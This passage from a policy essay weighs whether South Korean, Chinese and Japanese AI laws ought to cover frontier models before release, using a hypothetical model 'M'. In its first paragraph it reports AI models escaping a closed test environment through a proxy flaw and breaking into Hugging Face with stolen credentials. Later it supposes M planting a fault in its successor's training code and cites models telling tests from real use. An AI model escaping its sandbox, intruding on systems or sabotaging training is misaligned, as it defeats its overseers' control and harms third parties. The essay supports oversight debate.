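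The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the obvious counterexample. According to 하, OpenAI's models were in a closed test environment, with no customers using them, when they found an unknown flaw in a proxy server and reached the internet. They then got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other security flaws. Park makes a related objection to the Korean Act's focus on users, noting that environmental law protects everyone a dangerous product might affect, not only its buyers. Park had patients and job applicants in mind, but the objection also applies to a hospital whose network M broke into. Even harm that reaches people through a product can begin before its launch, if M leaves a fault in its successor's training code and the launch tests miss it.

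Defenders of the exemption can reply that breaking into computers is already illegal, and that one dramatic case should not outweigh everyday harm from products with millions of users. They could also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by about 100 experts. According to 하, the report found that today's AI cannot yet cause a loss of control, though it warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The point about existing law is only partly convincing, because a court can punish a break-in, but the threat of punishment does not help officials learn beforehand that M is capable of one.

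The premise about speed has the most official support. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote on 16 September 2026, "We cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development." According to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026), he argued that a leading country can adjust its pace, but that slowing down is entirely different for a country that is catching up and trying to create new markets.

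The other two governments have similar concerns. Article 3 of China's measures promises to emphasize development and security equally, with "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Han Kun (2023) found that the final measures were more tolerant of immature services than the draft was. Japan's Cabinet Office has said the country is far behind in developing models, and the November 2026 outline of amendments says that regulating AI development as such is inappropriate.

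Kim Sung-hoon, who heads the Korean developer Upstage, went further at a strategy committee seminar on 1 October. iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026) reports that he wants South Korea to acquire self-evolving AI first and consider safeguards afterwards, in line with global trends. That order is hard to defend for a model like M, because if safeguards are needed for AI that improves AI, a developer that adds them afterwards lacks them when they are most needed.

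Bae did not ask for that. He calls for "speed responsibility", meaning that the country should accelerate research and industrial use but have brakes that work when there is danger, according to the fuller account of his post in iNews24's *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (2026). The strategy committee likewise wants to build up Korea's own frontier models while making verification and control faster, according to 전자신문's *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”* (2026). Both statements are compatible with requiring a developer to tell someone what M is allowed to do.

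The claim that early rules slow companies down is also more confident than the evidence supports. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, cites a survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups had no system for complying with the AI Basic Act. This shows that they were unprepared, but not that the Act had delayed their research. Mok's historical example is a 2009 rule that forced websites to register users' real names. Hackers exposed the data of millions of people in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year. The example is a fair warning about being first, but the damage came from making companies collect sensitive data, which a duty to report on M would not require.

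A rule's burden depends on what it requires, and waiting for approval would be a far greater burden than hiring safety staff. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, training M to 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips costs about $139 million. Ten safety staff at $200,000 a year each would add $2 million, or about 1.4%. If officials took 30 days to approve each major experiment and M had to run them one after another, it could start only about six during its six months in-house.

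Defenders might answer that small duties tend to grow, and that Article 32 would apply first to the companies South Korea most wants to succeed. Bae's ministry is preparing a frontier-model project, which could well produce the first domestic model to pass the threshold. 하 notes that private investment in Korean AI last year was less than 1% of the American figure, so Korean developers have less money to spare. These are good reasons to keep the duties light but weaker reasons to have none, because a sensible developer would want logs and a way to stop M anyway. 서울신문 (2026) reports that the ministry expects clearer rules on high-impact AI to help the industry move faster.

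The third premise is partly true. M's developer may change it every week, so an official's test from March could be out of date in April, whereas anyone can study the failures of a deployed product. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, told the October seminar that the present legal categories, high-impact AI and AI with a large amount of compute, cannot adequately manage the risks of frontier models. But he wanted to add new technical and legal responses.

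Officials can learn a good deal by asking what permissions M has and who can stop it at night, without judging the model itself. The company can answer these questions while M is still changing.

Korea's technical ability is also growing. 하 reports that the country's AI safety institute has worked with Singapore to evaluate agents on tasks such as payments and writing. It also ran attack experiments on five models in a simulated social network for agents, where it saw attempts to extract sensitive information but no collective behaviour. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, says that tests during development are not enough for agents. M is already at work during its six months in-house, so his point is not a reason to wait until release.

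Developers themselves have begun to give outsiders earlier access. According to 민, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture will each spend at least $1 billion over five years on independent evaluation, in which evaluators will have access similar to that of employees. The companies still choose the evaluators and decide what they may see.

Defenders rightly warn that an inspector with such access could leak M's design, and the confidentiality duty in Article 19 of China's measures covers only assessments and inspections of services. They are also right that an official who examined M and found nothing wrong might falsely reassure the public. Both objections are strong reasons against requiring a licence for unfinished models, but much weaker reasons against requiring a company to report what it already knows.

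### Delaying a release or moving the research

A company could avoid or postpone some duties by keeping M from the public, most of all in China. On PwC's reading of the 2023 measures, it could sell other companies licences to use M internally without taking on any of a provider's duties. In South Korea, the first such licence would make the company M's developer under the Act. Under Japan's November outline, the company could postpone the new duties until M was part of a service with enough users.

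A company that waits gives up revenue from a public release and lets competitors launch first. China's tolerance for immature services also makes an early launch less risky. South Korea's grace period, which lasts until at least January 2027, even favours launching early.

Moving the research abroad would help less, because a service must follow the rules of the market where the company offers it. If a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the internet regulator notifies other bodies under Article 20 of the measures to take technical measures against it, which presumably include blocking. A developer that trained M in Tokyo and offered it in Shanghai would still have reason to use lawful training data. It would avoid Chinese ethics review, which covers research in China, but an ethics committee costs little compared with moving a laboratory. South Korea's Act also applies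 to conduct abroad that affects users in Korea.

Moving M out of Korea could create a duty that leaving it there would have avoided. If a Korean company transfers M to a Japanese subsidiary and engineers in Seoul keep using it over the network, the subsidiary could become an operator under the Korean Act, because it is a separate corporation that now provides AI to users in Korea.

Mok recounts that global platforms moved many of their servers from South Korea to neighbouring economies to avoid a rule unrelated to AI, the country's "sender pays" charges for network traffic. Those charges rise with use, whereas a risk report costs about the same however much M is used. Korean developers also have little to avoid yet, because the largest domestic models with published figures are far below 10^26 FLOP.

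Mok does not name any laboratory that has moved AI research because of the AI Basic Act, but the Act was only twelve days old when Mok wrote. It is unclear whether any developer has since moved research or held back a model because of the Act. A developer that had done so could give a commercial reason instead, such as cheaper electricity or a product that wasn't ready, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.
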